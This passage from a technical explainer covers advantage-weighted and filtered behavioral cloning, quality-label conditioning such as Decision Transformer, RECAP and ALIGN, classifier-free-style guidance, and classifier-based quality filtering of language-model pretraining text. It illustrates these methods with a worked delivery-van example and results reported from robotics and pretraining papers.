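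The forecourt becomes the most likely choice once β falls below about 1.1, although only one driver in twenty used it. The score counts only minutes, so it omits the risk to people walking to the pumps. Lowering β saves more time but increases that risk. The right value of β also depends on the units of the score. If the company switched from minutes to seconds and left β at 1, the policy would cut across the forecourt almost every time.

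### Weighting by single outcomes favors gambles

The formula needs the average result of an action, but each recording shows only one result. Take routes A (always 30 minutes) and B (20 minutes one time in ten, otherwise 40) again. Let the reward be minus the minutes taken, and weight each drive by its own recorded time. Compared with a drive on route A, a lucky drive on route B gets a weight of exp(10/β) and an unlucky one gets exp(−10/β), so the average weight of route B relative to route A is

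$$0.1\,e^{10/\beta} + 0.9\,e^{-10/\beta}$$

At β = 5, the ratio of route B's total weight to route A's is about 0.86, and weighting helps slightly. Half of the drivers take each route, so the clone takes route B 46% of the time and averages 33.7 minutes, against 34.0 for a plain clone. At β = 2, the ratio is about 15, so the clone takes the slower route B 94% of the time and averages 37.5 minutes. Weighting goes from helping to hurting when β drops below about 4.6.

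If the company weighted each drive by the average time of its route, the ratio would be exp(−8/β), which is 0.20 at β = 5 and 0.02 at β = 2. The clone would then average 31.3 minutes at β = 5 and 30.1 minutes at β = 2. The exponential grows so steeply that one lucky result outweighs many unlucky ones, and lowering the temperature β makes this worse.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge the same kind of bias. When their data came from several policies, they put one recorded return into the exponent where the derivation calls for an average, and they report that this worked well in their experiments. Most of those experiments were simulated walking tasks with almost no randomness, so they are a weak test of this bias. Peng and colleagues also blend recorded rewards with predictions from V, which reduces the influence of any single outcome.

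### What the variants change

Several research groups developed closely related methods within a few years. Grigsby and Qi (2021) describe a surprising amount of overlap among them in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate an action's value and in whether they use the advantage to weight the action or to decide whether to keep or discard it.

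| Method | Estimate behind the advantage | Use of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially weighted imitation (MARWIL, 2018) | Recorded returns | Exponential weight, after normalizing advantages by a running average |
| Advantage-weighted regression (2019) | Recorded returns blended with predictions | Exponential weight with a cap |
| Advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC, 2020) | A learned Q for the current policy | Exponential weight |
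| Critic-regularized regression (2020) | A learned Q for the current policy | Exponential weight, or keep only actions with positive advantage |
| Implicit Q-learning (2021) | A learned Q that assumes good choices later on | Exponential weight |
| Quantile-filtered imitation (2021) | Any estimate of Q | Keep only actions above a quantile |

A learned Q is a network trained on many recordings to predict the value of an action. If trained on the 500 drives along route B, it would predict about 38 minutes for each drive, lucky or not, which removes most of the bias toward gambles.

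It also helps with decisions that only work well together. Suppose that half of the drivers turn into a side street. This saves five minutes if they then take the second right, but only one in ten of them does, and the rest lose two minutes. The average result is 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.3 minutes, so advantage weighting with β = 1 cuts the side street's probability from 50% to 21%. In the same pass, it raises the probability of taking the second right from 10% to 99%. The policy now usually avoids the side street, even though taking it would save almost five minutes on average.

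Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues (2026), in *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning*, trace this problem to using the recorded situations in place of those π would encounter. This makes the objective a biased approximation of total reward that improves one decision at a time. When an outcome depends on several decisions, the policy can move away from better behavior until later value estimates correct it. Their alternative credits several consecutive decisions within one update. It learned faster than a tuned version of advantage-weighted regression on a test task with delayed rewards, but only matched PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, on four classic control tasks. The difficulty therefore seems to matter most when rewards come late.

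Implicit Q-learning addresses the problem by fitting V with a lopsided squared error that penalizes guesses below an action's value more than guesses above it, so V settles above the demonstrators' average. If underestimates count nine times as much as overestimates, V after the side street rises from −1.3 to 1.5 minutes. The method uses this higher V to compute Q for the earlier turn, and at β = 1 the weighted policy enters the side street 82% of the time. It estimates all of these values from recorded actions, so it never needs the value of an action that nobody tried.

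### Filtering actions by quantile

A designer can also apply a hard filter to single actions. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning*, keep an action if its estimated value is among the top fraction q of the actions that the demonstrators would take in the same situation. The resulting policy is

$$\pi_q(a\mid s) = \frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{q} \quad \text{if } Q(s,a)\ge V_q(s), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

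V_q(s) is the threshold value that only the top fraction q of the demonstrators' actions in s reach. To estimate it, Brandfonbrener and colleagues train a clone on all the data, draw many actions from it in s, estimate the value of each, and find the value that the top fraction q reach. With q = 0.3 at the junction, the filter drops waiting and keeps the slip road and the forecourt in their original proportions, which gives probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. The forecourt is three times as good as the slip road, but the filter raises both probabilities by the same factor because both actions reach the threshold.

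On the company's 20 segments, this filter can keep the good half of every drive, so the company doesn't have to find drives that are good throughout. Its setting, q, is also easier to choose than β, because q = 0.1 keeps about a tenth of the recorded actions in any task, whatever the scale of the rewards. A designer who knows roughly how much data a network needs can therefore work out a reasonable q.

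Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the filtered policy improves on the demonstrators. The limit is the improvement predicted by the estimated Q, minus error terms that grow as q shrinks. If estimation errors fall with the square root of the amount of data, the fastest-growing term scales as 1/q^1.5, so halving q makes it about 2.8 times larger. They consider the limit too pessimistic about the effect of leaving the demonstrators' usual situations. But in a small synthetic problem with 50 training runs per setting, the trade-off between predicted improvement and error appeared as predicted, and the best q depended on the size of the dataset.

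They also compared filtering and weighting on D4RL, using recordings of simulated robots controlled by a moderately good policy. The exponential weights and the quantile filter used the same method to estimate values.

| Simulated robot | Plain clone | Clone of the best trajectories | Exponential weights | Quantile filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 41.9 | 42.3 | 48.4 | 50.6 |
| Walker | 68.6 | 73.7 | 81.8 | 83.7 |
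| Hopper | 49.9 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 62.8 |

Selecting individual actions beat selecting whole trajectories on all three datasets. Each score is the average of three training runs at the best of several settings, so the small gaps on the hopper are weak evidence. The hard filter beat exponential weights by only one to three points.

### Capping weights and sampling by weight

Exponential weights can become very large. At the junction with β = 0.5, the forecourt's weight is e^5.2, or about 181, while waiting gets 0.45. A few weights this large can destabilize training, so Peng and colleagues cap every weight at 20.

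The cap also changes how strongly the method favors each action. With a cap of 20 and β = 0.5, the junction policy becomes roughly (0.15, 0.39, 0.47) instead of (0.03, 0.08, 0.89). If the temperature β keeps falling, every better-than-average action reaches the cap and the weight of every worse one drops to zero, so the policy becomes (0, 0.83, 0.17) instead of singling out the best action. A filter that keeps all actions with positive advantage would produce the same policy, and both Brandfonbrener and colleagues and Grigsby and Qi note this convergence. With Peng and colleagues' settings, any advantage above 0.15 reaches the cap, so their method may act more like a filter than its formula suggests, depending on the scale of the rewards.

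Some designers apply the weights by sampling, so that an example with twice the weight enters training twice as often. The expected result is the same as weighting the loss, but less computation goes to examples with little weight. Grigsby and Qi found that the learned Q-function typically assigned a negative advantage to more than half of a dataset, and sometimes to 90% of it. In the 90% case, if a filter keeps only positive advantages, a uniformly sampled batch of 512 examples contains only about 50 that affect the policy.

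### Noisy and corrupted data

In 2021, Grigsby and Qi tested how much bad data these methods could tolerate. They recorded simulated robots at five levels of skill and mixed the recordings into nine datasets. In the hardest mixture that contained expert behavior, poor examples outnumbered expert ones by nearly 65 to 1. On a walking task scored from 0 to 1,000, a policy cloned from that whole dataset scored 69, one cloned from only the actions with positive advantage scored 502, and adding sampling by advantage raised the score to 828. On a dataset containing only recordings from policies slightly better than random, the three methods scored 44, 467 and 538. Filtering by trajectory could hardly have produced the gains on that dataset, because none of its trajectories were good.

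Sampling by advantage helps less when the data is already good. On a reaching task with only high-quality recordings, it lowered the filtered clone's average score from 451 to 137, though the scores behind the 451 average varied widely between runs. Grigsby and Qi attribute such losses to overfitting.

The same experiments show how hard it is to choose β. They tested nine versions of exponential weighting on three D4RL tasks, varying the temperature and how the advantages were rescaled or capped. One version scored highest of the nine on the walker (4,509) and lowest on the hopper (26). The researchers used a yes-or-no filter for the rest of their work because it has no temperature to tune.

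Advantage weighting also magnifies errors in the value estimate. At β = 0.5, overestimating an action by one minute multiplies its weight by about 7.4. Grigsby and Qi tested deliberately bad data on a simple task in which a weak car has to reverse to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The filter solved the task when random actions outnumbered expert ones nine to one, but failed when the other actions came from a driver who nearly reached the top and then turned back. They think the bad actions were so concentrated in a few situations that the learned Q overestimated their value. Sampling by advantage fixed this case because it rarely picked actions with only slightly positive estimates.

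*CAWR* (Hu, 2025) identifies another weakness, in how weighted cloning handles poor actions in the data, which the paper calls "corruption". Many policies model the next action as a bell curve of fixed width, and weighted cloning then minimizes a weighted squared error. Squared error gives distant examples a strong pull even when their weights are small. Suppose half of the drivers leave a slip road at 40 km/h and half at 100, and the weighting counts the slower drivers five times as much. The fitted curve peaks at (5 × 40 + 100)/6 = 50 km/h, a speed at which nobody drove. Using absolute error instead would put the peak at 40.

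Hu tested several such error functions, including two new ones, together with sampling by advantage. On a dataset that mixed medium and expert recordings of the half-cheetah, a plain clone scored 62.0, Hu's rerun of implicit Q-learning scored 62.6, and absolute error alone scored 59.1. Adding sampling by advantage raised the score to 92.6 with squared error and 93.3 with absolute error, so nearly all of the gain came from the sampling. The gain over published results is smaller, since the original report on implicit Q-learning gives a score of 86.7. Hu also reports the best score reached so far in training instead of the final one, which inflates the results of methods with unstable scores.

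Some of the gain may come from sharper selection. Hu samples actions by advantage and then weights the sampled actions by advantage again. If both steps use the same exponential rule without a cap, this squares each action's weight, which is equivalent to halving β. The results also depended on the combination of error function and sampling rule. On a medium-quality hopper dataset, the error function least sensitive to distant actions scored 76 without sampling by advantage and between 30 and 96 with it, depending on the sampling rule.

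### Use in robot models in 2026

Advantage weighting has since moved from small simulated robots to large vision-language-action models, which turn camera images, usually with a written instruction, into movements. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes an entry in a contest in folding garments with two robot arms. The entry placed first of 62 teams in the simulation round, succeeding at 79.6% of folds, and second in the final on physical robots.

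Larchenko applies the weights entirely through sampling. The chance that a recorded frame enters training is proportional to exp(A), where A is the advantage, limited to between −2 and 2, so the most favored frames appear about 55 times as often as the least favored. The policy also receives the advantage as an input during training, which labels each frame by quality. Larchenko prefers these techniques to methods that push probability away from bad actions, because valid movements are a tiny part of what the network could produce, and pushing away from a bad action tends to produce an invalid one. However, weighting and labeling discover little, because they only shift probability toward actions the policy already produces. There were few controlled comparisons, so it is unclear how much the weighting contributed to the contest result.

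In *ALOE*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test. They fine-tuned a pretrained model of about three billion parameters on four tasks with physical robots. In each round the robot attempted the task, a person took over when it failed, and the recordings were added to the training data. One group of policies cloned only the successful recordings, which amounts to filtered cloning with success as the score. Another used advantage-weighted regression based on recorded returns. Their own method, ALOE, bases the same kind of weighting on a learned Q for the current policy. It limits the exponent from above and below, and takes the lower of two value estimates to avoid overrating unfamiliar actions. The table gives success rates in percent, from 60 attempts per task for each final policy.

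| Task | Starting clone | Clone of successes only | Advantage-weighted regression | ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a phone | 5 | 43 | 65 | 80 |
| Folding laundry | 15 | 43 | 52 | 59 |
| Sorting products | 5 | 82 | 80 | 87 |
| Assembling a phone kit | 10 | 55 | 80 | 95 |

Weighting by action clearly beat cloning the successes on the two phone tasks, which require the most precision. It did not help with sorting. On objects the robot had never seen, advantage-weighted regression succeeded 39% of the time, against 63% for cloning the successes and 69% for ALOE. Yang and colleagues attribute most of ALOE's gain to better value estimates. Removing the limit on the weights lowered success rates by two to five points, within the margin of error, but made the training loss about eight times as variable.

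People also provided a shrinking share of the demonstrations in these robot experiments. On the phone assembly task, a person was in control for 81% of recorded frames at first and 6% by the end of training. Advantage weighting keeps a policy close to whatever data it reweights, and by the later rounds most of the new data came from the robot itself.

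## Labelling demonstrations by quality instead of discarding them

Filtering discards the weaker demonstrations, and sharp advantage weighting almost ignores them. An alternative is to keep all the demonstrations and label each example by quality. The policy learns to predict the action from both the situation and the label, and at deployment it receives the best label.

Suppose the company labels every recorded action at the red-light junction as good or bad, according to how far the van got in the next few minutes. As before, 70% of drivers wait, 25% take the slip road and 5% cut across the forecourt. Waiting earns a good label 10% of the time, the slip road 50% and the forecourt 90%. By Bayes' rule, a policy asked for good driving chooses action a with probability

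$$\pi(a\mid s,\text{good}) = \mu(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{good}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{good}\mid s)}$$

Overall, 24% of the actions carry a good label (0.70 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.24). The policy therefore waits with probability 0.29, takes the slip road with probability 0.52 and crosses the forecourt with probability 0.19.

The formula has the same form as the one for a filter. With unlimited data and a perfect network, conditioning on the good label would give exactly the policy that comes from cloning only the good examples, so any benefit of labels has to come from making better use of limited data. A filter would discard 76% of the actions at this junction. The labelled policy trains on them too, and can learn from them what the junction looks like and how to steer through it. The risk is that the network learns to ignore the label and imitates all the demonstrators regardless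 of quality.

### Using the score as the label

Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, labels each step with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step to the end of the trajectory. If the total reward is minus the driving time in minutes, the label for a 30-minute drive starts at −30 and becomes −28 after a two-minute first segment. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the next action from the recent labels, situations and actions. When using the trained model, the company enters a target, say −25, and subtracts each reward as it arrives, so the target after a two-minute segment is −23. RvS, a simpler method from the same year, uses a small network whose only inputs are the current situation and the average reward still wanted per step.

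Like filtering by outcome, both methods fail to separate luck from skill, so requesting a 20-minute drive sends every van to the drawbridge on route B.

Numerical labels, unlike filters, also let a user request a score higher than any in the data. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested such requests on D4RL's simulated robots in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The policies' scores followed the requested score up to about the best in the recordings. Beyond that, RvS's scores often collapsed, especially on a walker dataset made up mostly of poor trajectories, while Decision Transformer's stayed steady.

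Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was steady because it could ignore an unfamiliar target. It receives the target and the situation as separate inputs, and a transformer can give any input little weight. When they merged the two inputs, performance again fell quickly once the target left the range of the data. The original version seems to be reliable because it ignores such targets, which is reassuring for safety but means that setting a higher target does not produce a better policy.

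Their remedy for RvS has two parts. The first samples high-scoring trajectories more often without removing the others. The second takes the best 5% of trajectories, raises their labels above the highest score in the data, and penalizes the policy for departing from the recorded actions. When asked for a score higher than any in the data, the policy then does roughly what the best demonstrators did. The table gives average scores over nine datasets, with every policy asked for an expert's score.

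| Training data for RvS | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All trajectories equally | 64.6 | 73.1 |
| All, weighted toward high scores | 61.7 | 76.5 |
| Top 10% only | 56.5 | 71.8 |

Weighting beat hard filtering by about five points in both columns. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the filter removing 90% of trajectories, which leaves the policy too little data to learn from reliably. But compared with training on all trajectories equally, weighting raised the average score only with the penalty, and hard filtering lowered it with or without the penalty. About 7.7 of the 8.5 points that the penalty adds in the first row come from the half-cheetah, where plain RvS had failed (scoring −0.4 on one dataset).

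The same comparison includes a filtered clone without labels, which averaged 74.0. The full remedy averaged 2.5 points higher, and its lead came from the datasets with the poorest recordings, where it scored 67.0 against the filtered clone's 59.7. On the datasets that contained expert recordings, the filtered clone was slightly ahead. The labels seem to help when even the top tenth of the data is mediocre.

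Asking a policy for a higher score than any in the data sometimes works. In the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, Nguyen and colleagues set the target at five times the best recorded score, and the policy with both remedies scored well above that best. But the recorded play was poor, and in Qbert an offline reinforcement learning method scored more than five times as high.

### Quality tokens in language-model pretraining

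Two labels can be enough to mark quality. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored passages of training text automatically and put a special token before each one to mark it as good or bad. When they used the model, they started its text with the good token. They did this separately for three kinds of unwanted output: offensive text, personal information and badly formatted code.

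In one study, labelling gave a better trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and keeping the model's abilities than filtering, advantage weighting and two other training objectives. It cut the rate of unwanted text by up to a factor of ten, including under adversarial prompts designed to provoke it, and the model did about as well on other language tasks as one trained in the ordinary way. The models were small by later standards, so the size of the effect may not be the same in larger models.

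### RECAP, a labelling method for robots

The largest test of labelling on physical robots comes from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, also called π\*0.6, and RECAP, the method used to train it. RECAP combines human demonstrations with the robot's own attempts and uses labels to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

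The company pretrains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one task. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong. All of this goes into the dataset, including the failures.

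Next, a separate network learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt, so the value V of a situation is roughly minus the number of steps left until success. The advantage of an action compares this prediction before and after a stretch of N = 50 steps:

$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

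Here o is what the robot observes. Suppose the network predicts 1,000 more steps to fold a shirt, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If the robot instead drops a sleeve and the prediction rises to 1,050, the advantage is −100. Looking only 50 steps ahead limits the effect of luck, since nothing that happens later in the attempt changes the label. In pretraining, Amin and colleagues use the result of the whole episode because it takes less computation, although it makes the labels noisier.

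RECAP then reduces the advantage to one bit. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the words "Advantage: positive" go into the model's text input, and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The threshold is set so that about 30% of the demonstrations get a positive label in pretraining and about 40% of the robot's attempts get one during fine-tuning. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, Amin and colleagues set it so that only 10% did. They label every human correction positive regardless of its advantage because they assume experts correct well, though they concede that experts can't guarantee consistent quality when they interrupt a running robot.

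Finally, the model trains on all the data by ordinary supervised learning, and when it is used, it always receives the positive label. The company can repeat the cycle, restarting each round from the pretrained model instead of the previous round's model. Amin and colleagues found this useful for preventing drift.

### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested the model on folding laundry, making a double espresso on a commercial machine, and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. On the espresso task and the harder laundry task, which they measured with button-up shirts, training on the robot's own experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with fine-tuning the same model only on demonstrations. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the harder laundry task. The model made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

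On boxes, each round added 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. Successes per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts with no corrections raised successes per hour by 50%, so labels on the robot's own behavior can be enough to improve it.

In another experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues conclude that RECAP can remove a specific fault without any human corrections. However, their appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections among the data for this experiment, alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed to the success rate.

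RECAP's developers chose labels over weighting because weighting ignores much of the data and so amounts to a kind of filtering. To test this choice, they trained two alternatives on the same T-shirt and shorts data. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but worked slowly, and a version of PPO did not perform well. Both struggled to improve on the starting policy. The comparison covers only one task, was run by the company that developed RECAP, and started the weighted policy from a model that had not trained with labels. Yang and colleagues got large gains from advantage weighting on their own robot tasks, so it is too early to call labelling generally better.

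### Better labels, and labels that matter

Other groups soon rebuilt RECAP. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies its labels to humanoid robots in shops and, like RECAP, marks every human correction as positive. *DistAL* (2026) adds the labels to an older Physical Intelligence model and gets its best results by freezing the part that processes images and language and training only the part that generates movements.

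*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with the label. It may be wrong, because it comes from subtracting one imperfect prediction from another and applying a threshold to the difference. Even a correct label may have little effect, because a few words of text must pass through the whole language model before they reach the part that generates movements.

To get better labels, ALIGN trains a classifier to predict whether two moments from one recording are at least 30 frames apart. The classifier learns from clean demonstrations, where elapsed time is a fair stand-in for progress. When a robot fumbles and retries, the classifier should detect little progress and give a bad label. ALIGN feeds the label directly into every layer of the movement generator.

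Wang and colleagues tested this on two tasks with 100 clean demonstrations each and 100 more that contained deliberate mistakes and retries. The table gives success rates from 30 attempts per policy. "RECAP-style" refers only to the labelling step, without RECAP's rounds of practice.

| Policy | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of clean demonstrations | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Clone of all demonstrations | 50.0% | 3.3% |
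| RECAP-style labels, as text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ALIGN's labels, as text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's labels, fed into every layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Adding the messy demonstrations did little for a plain clone, but they became useful with good labels. This is the best evidence here for labelling over filtering out whole demonstrations, since the first row is what a perfect filter would give. The main results do not include a clone trained only on frames labelled good, so they do not show how much the frames labelled bad contributed. With 30 attempts per policy, the smaller gaps on each task could be chance.

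When Wang and colleagues used three classes (forward, neutral and backward) instead of two, success fell from 56.7% to 33.3% on the key and from 90.0% to 86.7% on the bowls. In *GigaBrain-0.5M\**, a report from the company GigaAI, however, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that one bit tells the policy too little. Their model also receives a prediction of what the cameras will see next, and they report success rates about 30 points above their own rebuilt version of RECAP on packing boxes and making espresso. Both results could be right, because a predicted future carries information about the scene that a third quality class does not. The GigaAI figures still need an independent test.

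### Guidance

A two-valued label leaves no higher number to ask for, but designers can exaggerate its effect. The technique, called guidance, comes from image generators. It raises the label's influence to a power w:

$$\pi_w(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \mu(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s,\text{good})}{\mu(a\mid s)}\right)^{w} \;\propto\; \mu(a\mid s)\,P(\text{good}\mid s,a)^{w}$$

Setting w = 0 gives the plain clone, and w = 1 gives the policy conditioned on the good label. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference between these two policies. At the junction, the probability of each route is its share of drivers times its factor (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9) raised to the power w, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

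| w | Wait | Slip road | Forecourt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Guidance works much like the temperature in advantage weighting. If the probability of a good label is proportional to exp(A/β), raising it to the power w gives exp(wA/β), which is the same as dividing the temperature by w. But β is fixed during training, whereas anyone running the trained policy can increase w.

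The effect depends on how noisy the labels are. If the slip road and the forecourt always earned a good label and waiting never did, every w above zero would give the same policy, (0, 0.83, 0.17), because raising 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged.

RECAP's network generates a robot's continuous movements by starting from random noise and correcting it in small steps. RECAP omits the quality label from 30% of training examples, so the same network learns to make these corrections with and without it. Guidance takes the correction without the label and adds w times the difference that the label makes. This can produce behavior that the demonstrators rarely showed. Suppose a network models drivers' speed on a road as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 km/h, centered on 50 km/h without the label and 55 km/h with it. Guidance with w = 3 moves the center to 65 km/h, a speed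 that only about one in 740 of all drivers exceeds.

Amin and colleagues saw a version of this problem when high values of w pushed the robot's movements toward the edge of what it had learned and could make them too aggressive. RECAP therefore uses w = 1 by default and values of about 1.5 to 2.5 where they help. To make the policy more selective, they mainly raise the threshold for a positive label.

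That choice limits how far the policy can move from the data. If 30% of the recorded actions in a situation are good, a policy with w = 1 can make an action at most 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 times as likely as it was in the data. Tightening the threshold to 10% raises the limit to 10. With guidance, the limit in the 30% case is (1/0.3)^w, so at w = 2.5 a rare action that always earns a good label could become about 20 times as likely without any change to the data or the threshold.

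## Quality filters for language-model training text

Language models imitate far more people than robots do, but the web pages they learn from don't come with scores such as driving time or task success. Developers therefore train a small model to rate each page, then train the language model on only the highest-rated pages. This method, called classifier-based quality filtering, is a form of filtered behavioral cloning that uses the classifier's rating as the score.

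### From a reference set to a filtered crawl

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) set out the procedure in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, an analysis first released in October 2025. The designers start with a huge web crawl of mixed quality and a much smaller reference set of text they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, textbooks or answers to questions. The reference sets in the paper's experiments ranged from 2,250 documents to 6.3 million.

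An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar content get similar lists. The designers then train a classifier to tell the two collections apart using only these lists, with equal numbers of documents from each. Nait Saada and colleagues used 384 numbers per document and logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The classifier's score s(x) is its estimate of the probability that document x came from the reference set.

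Finally, the designers score a sample of the crawl to find the threshold that only the top fraction q reaches. They then train the language model on the documents above it. At q = 0.1, their crawl of 32 trillion tokens shrinks to 3.2 trillion.

Luck can't distort this score as it did the driving times, because the score depends only on the text. But the classifier learns to tell which collection a document came from, so any feature that differs between the two collections can raise a document's score, even if it is unrelated to quality.

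### From GPT-3 to Nemotron-CC

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was an early large model to use such a classifier. Its developers sampled pages at random, with better odds for higher scores, rather than applying a strict threshold. The survey *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023) describes this kind of sampling as a way to limit the effect of the classifier's biases by letting in some low-scoring pages. It also describes an early reference set made up of Wikipedia, web books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Meta's LLaMA (2023) used Wikipedia as its reference set, and Google's PaLM used Wikipedia and books.

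FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in 2024, uses no reference set. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) explain in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* that a large language model graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model, fast enough to rate a whole crawl, then learned to predict those grades. According to Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, models trained on FineWeb-Edu needed only a tenth as many tokens to match models trained on 350 billion tokens of raw English text.

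DCLM, a research project from the same year, also used a reference set, but its developers chose it by testing many candidates and measuring how the resulting models did on benchmarks. The best-performing set combined OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of machine-generated questions and answers, with posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things to beginners. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) report in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* that DCLM's simple word-based classifier did better than filters that used embeddings or grades from a language model.

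Nvidia's Nemotron-CC sorted pages into quality tiers with several classifiers and used a language model to rewrite the lowest tier once and the highest tier in five different styles. This rewriting produced 1.9 trillion of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models, included machine-written textbook passages in the reference set alongside real teaching materials. Many recent filters therefore favor human writing that resembles a language model's prose or that a language model graded highly.

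### The score is a ratio

If the classifier is as accurate as possible, its score has a simple form:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of document x in the reference set and p_web(x) is its probability in the crawl. The score rises whenever the ratio r(x) = p_ref(x)/p_web(x) rises, so the filter ranks documents by that ratio. A document can rank high because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web. (FineWeb-Edu's scorer predicts grades, so this formula does not apply to it.)

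In an invented example, explanations make up 70% of the reference set and 10% of the crawl, a ratio of 7. Worked physics problems make up 20% and 1%, a ratio of 20, and casual chat makes up 10% and 89%, a ratio of 0.11. The table shows what the filter keeps at three settings, and the KL divergence of the reference set from a model trained on the kept text. The model is assumed to give a probability of 0.001 to any kind of document missing from its training data.

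| Selection fraction q | Explanations | Physics problems | Chat | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 1.74 |
| 0.11 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.73 |

The mild filter brings the training text much closer to the reference set. The strict filter leaves it further away than no filter would, because it keeps only physics problems, which are the least like the rest of the web. Ranking documents by p_ref alone would have put explanations first.

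Nait Saada and colleagues rewrite the filtered distribution as a reweighted version of the reference set. Above the threshold τ, it is proportional to

$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\cdot\frac{1}{r(x)}, \qquad r(x) \ge \tau$$

and below the threshold it is zero. They conclude that the filter also filters the reference set, dropping the parts of it that look like ordinary web text. The formula has a second consequence, which works in the opposite direction. Among documents that pass, the most distinctive ones count least, because the filter keeps them in the crawl's proportions. At q = 0.11, physics problems are one in eleven of the kept documents, although the reference set has two of them for every seven explanations.

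### Better answers but worse prediction of the reference set

Nait Saada and colleagues trained language models with 350 million parameters on text filtered with different reference sets and selection fractions. They measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and how well it predicted the reference set used to filter its training text.

Accuracy generally rose as the filter kept a smaller fraction of the text. This held for OpenOrca (machine-written answers to instructions), KnowledgePile (knowledge-heavy web text), DCLM's reference set and ARC-Easy itself, which gave the best results. The exception was OpenWebMath, a mathematics collection, for which accuracy dipped at the smallest fractions, probably because the filter selected text that was too specialized.

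Prediction loss on the reference set, by contrast, fell and then rose as q shrank for every set except ARC-Easy. For a sufficiently powerful model, this loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence of the reference set from the filtered text, so the rise means the filtered text was moving away from the reference set. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

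The researchers then split KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As the filter tightened, loss on the highest-scoring tenth fell steadily, while loss on the lowest-scoring tenth rose sharply. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, but fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole reference set did not. The filter therefore seems to favor the part of the reference set that helps with the benchmark.

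They also compared the filter with importance sampling, which picks web documents so that the mix matches the reference set. With OpenOrca as the reference, models trained on importance-sampled text predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on filtered text, but scored lower on ARC-Easy. When ARC-Easy was the reference set, matching it closely also improved ARC-Easy accuracy. Imitating a reference group faithfully is therefore the better aim only if the group's text closely matches the task.

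In another experiment, the researchers trained a model directly on the 20% of the crawl most like OpenOrca, and it reached an accuracy of 50.1%. They then used that 20% as the reference set to filter the crawl again, and a model trained on the new top 1% reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtered text can be better than the reference set even when the reference set is large enough to train on. But the second model was trained on a 1% selection and the first on a 20% selection, so some of the gain may come simply from tighter filtering.

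### Removing noise instead of seeking gold

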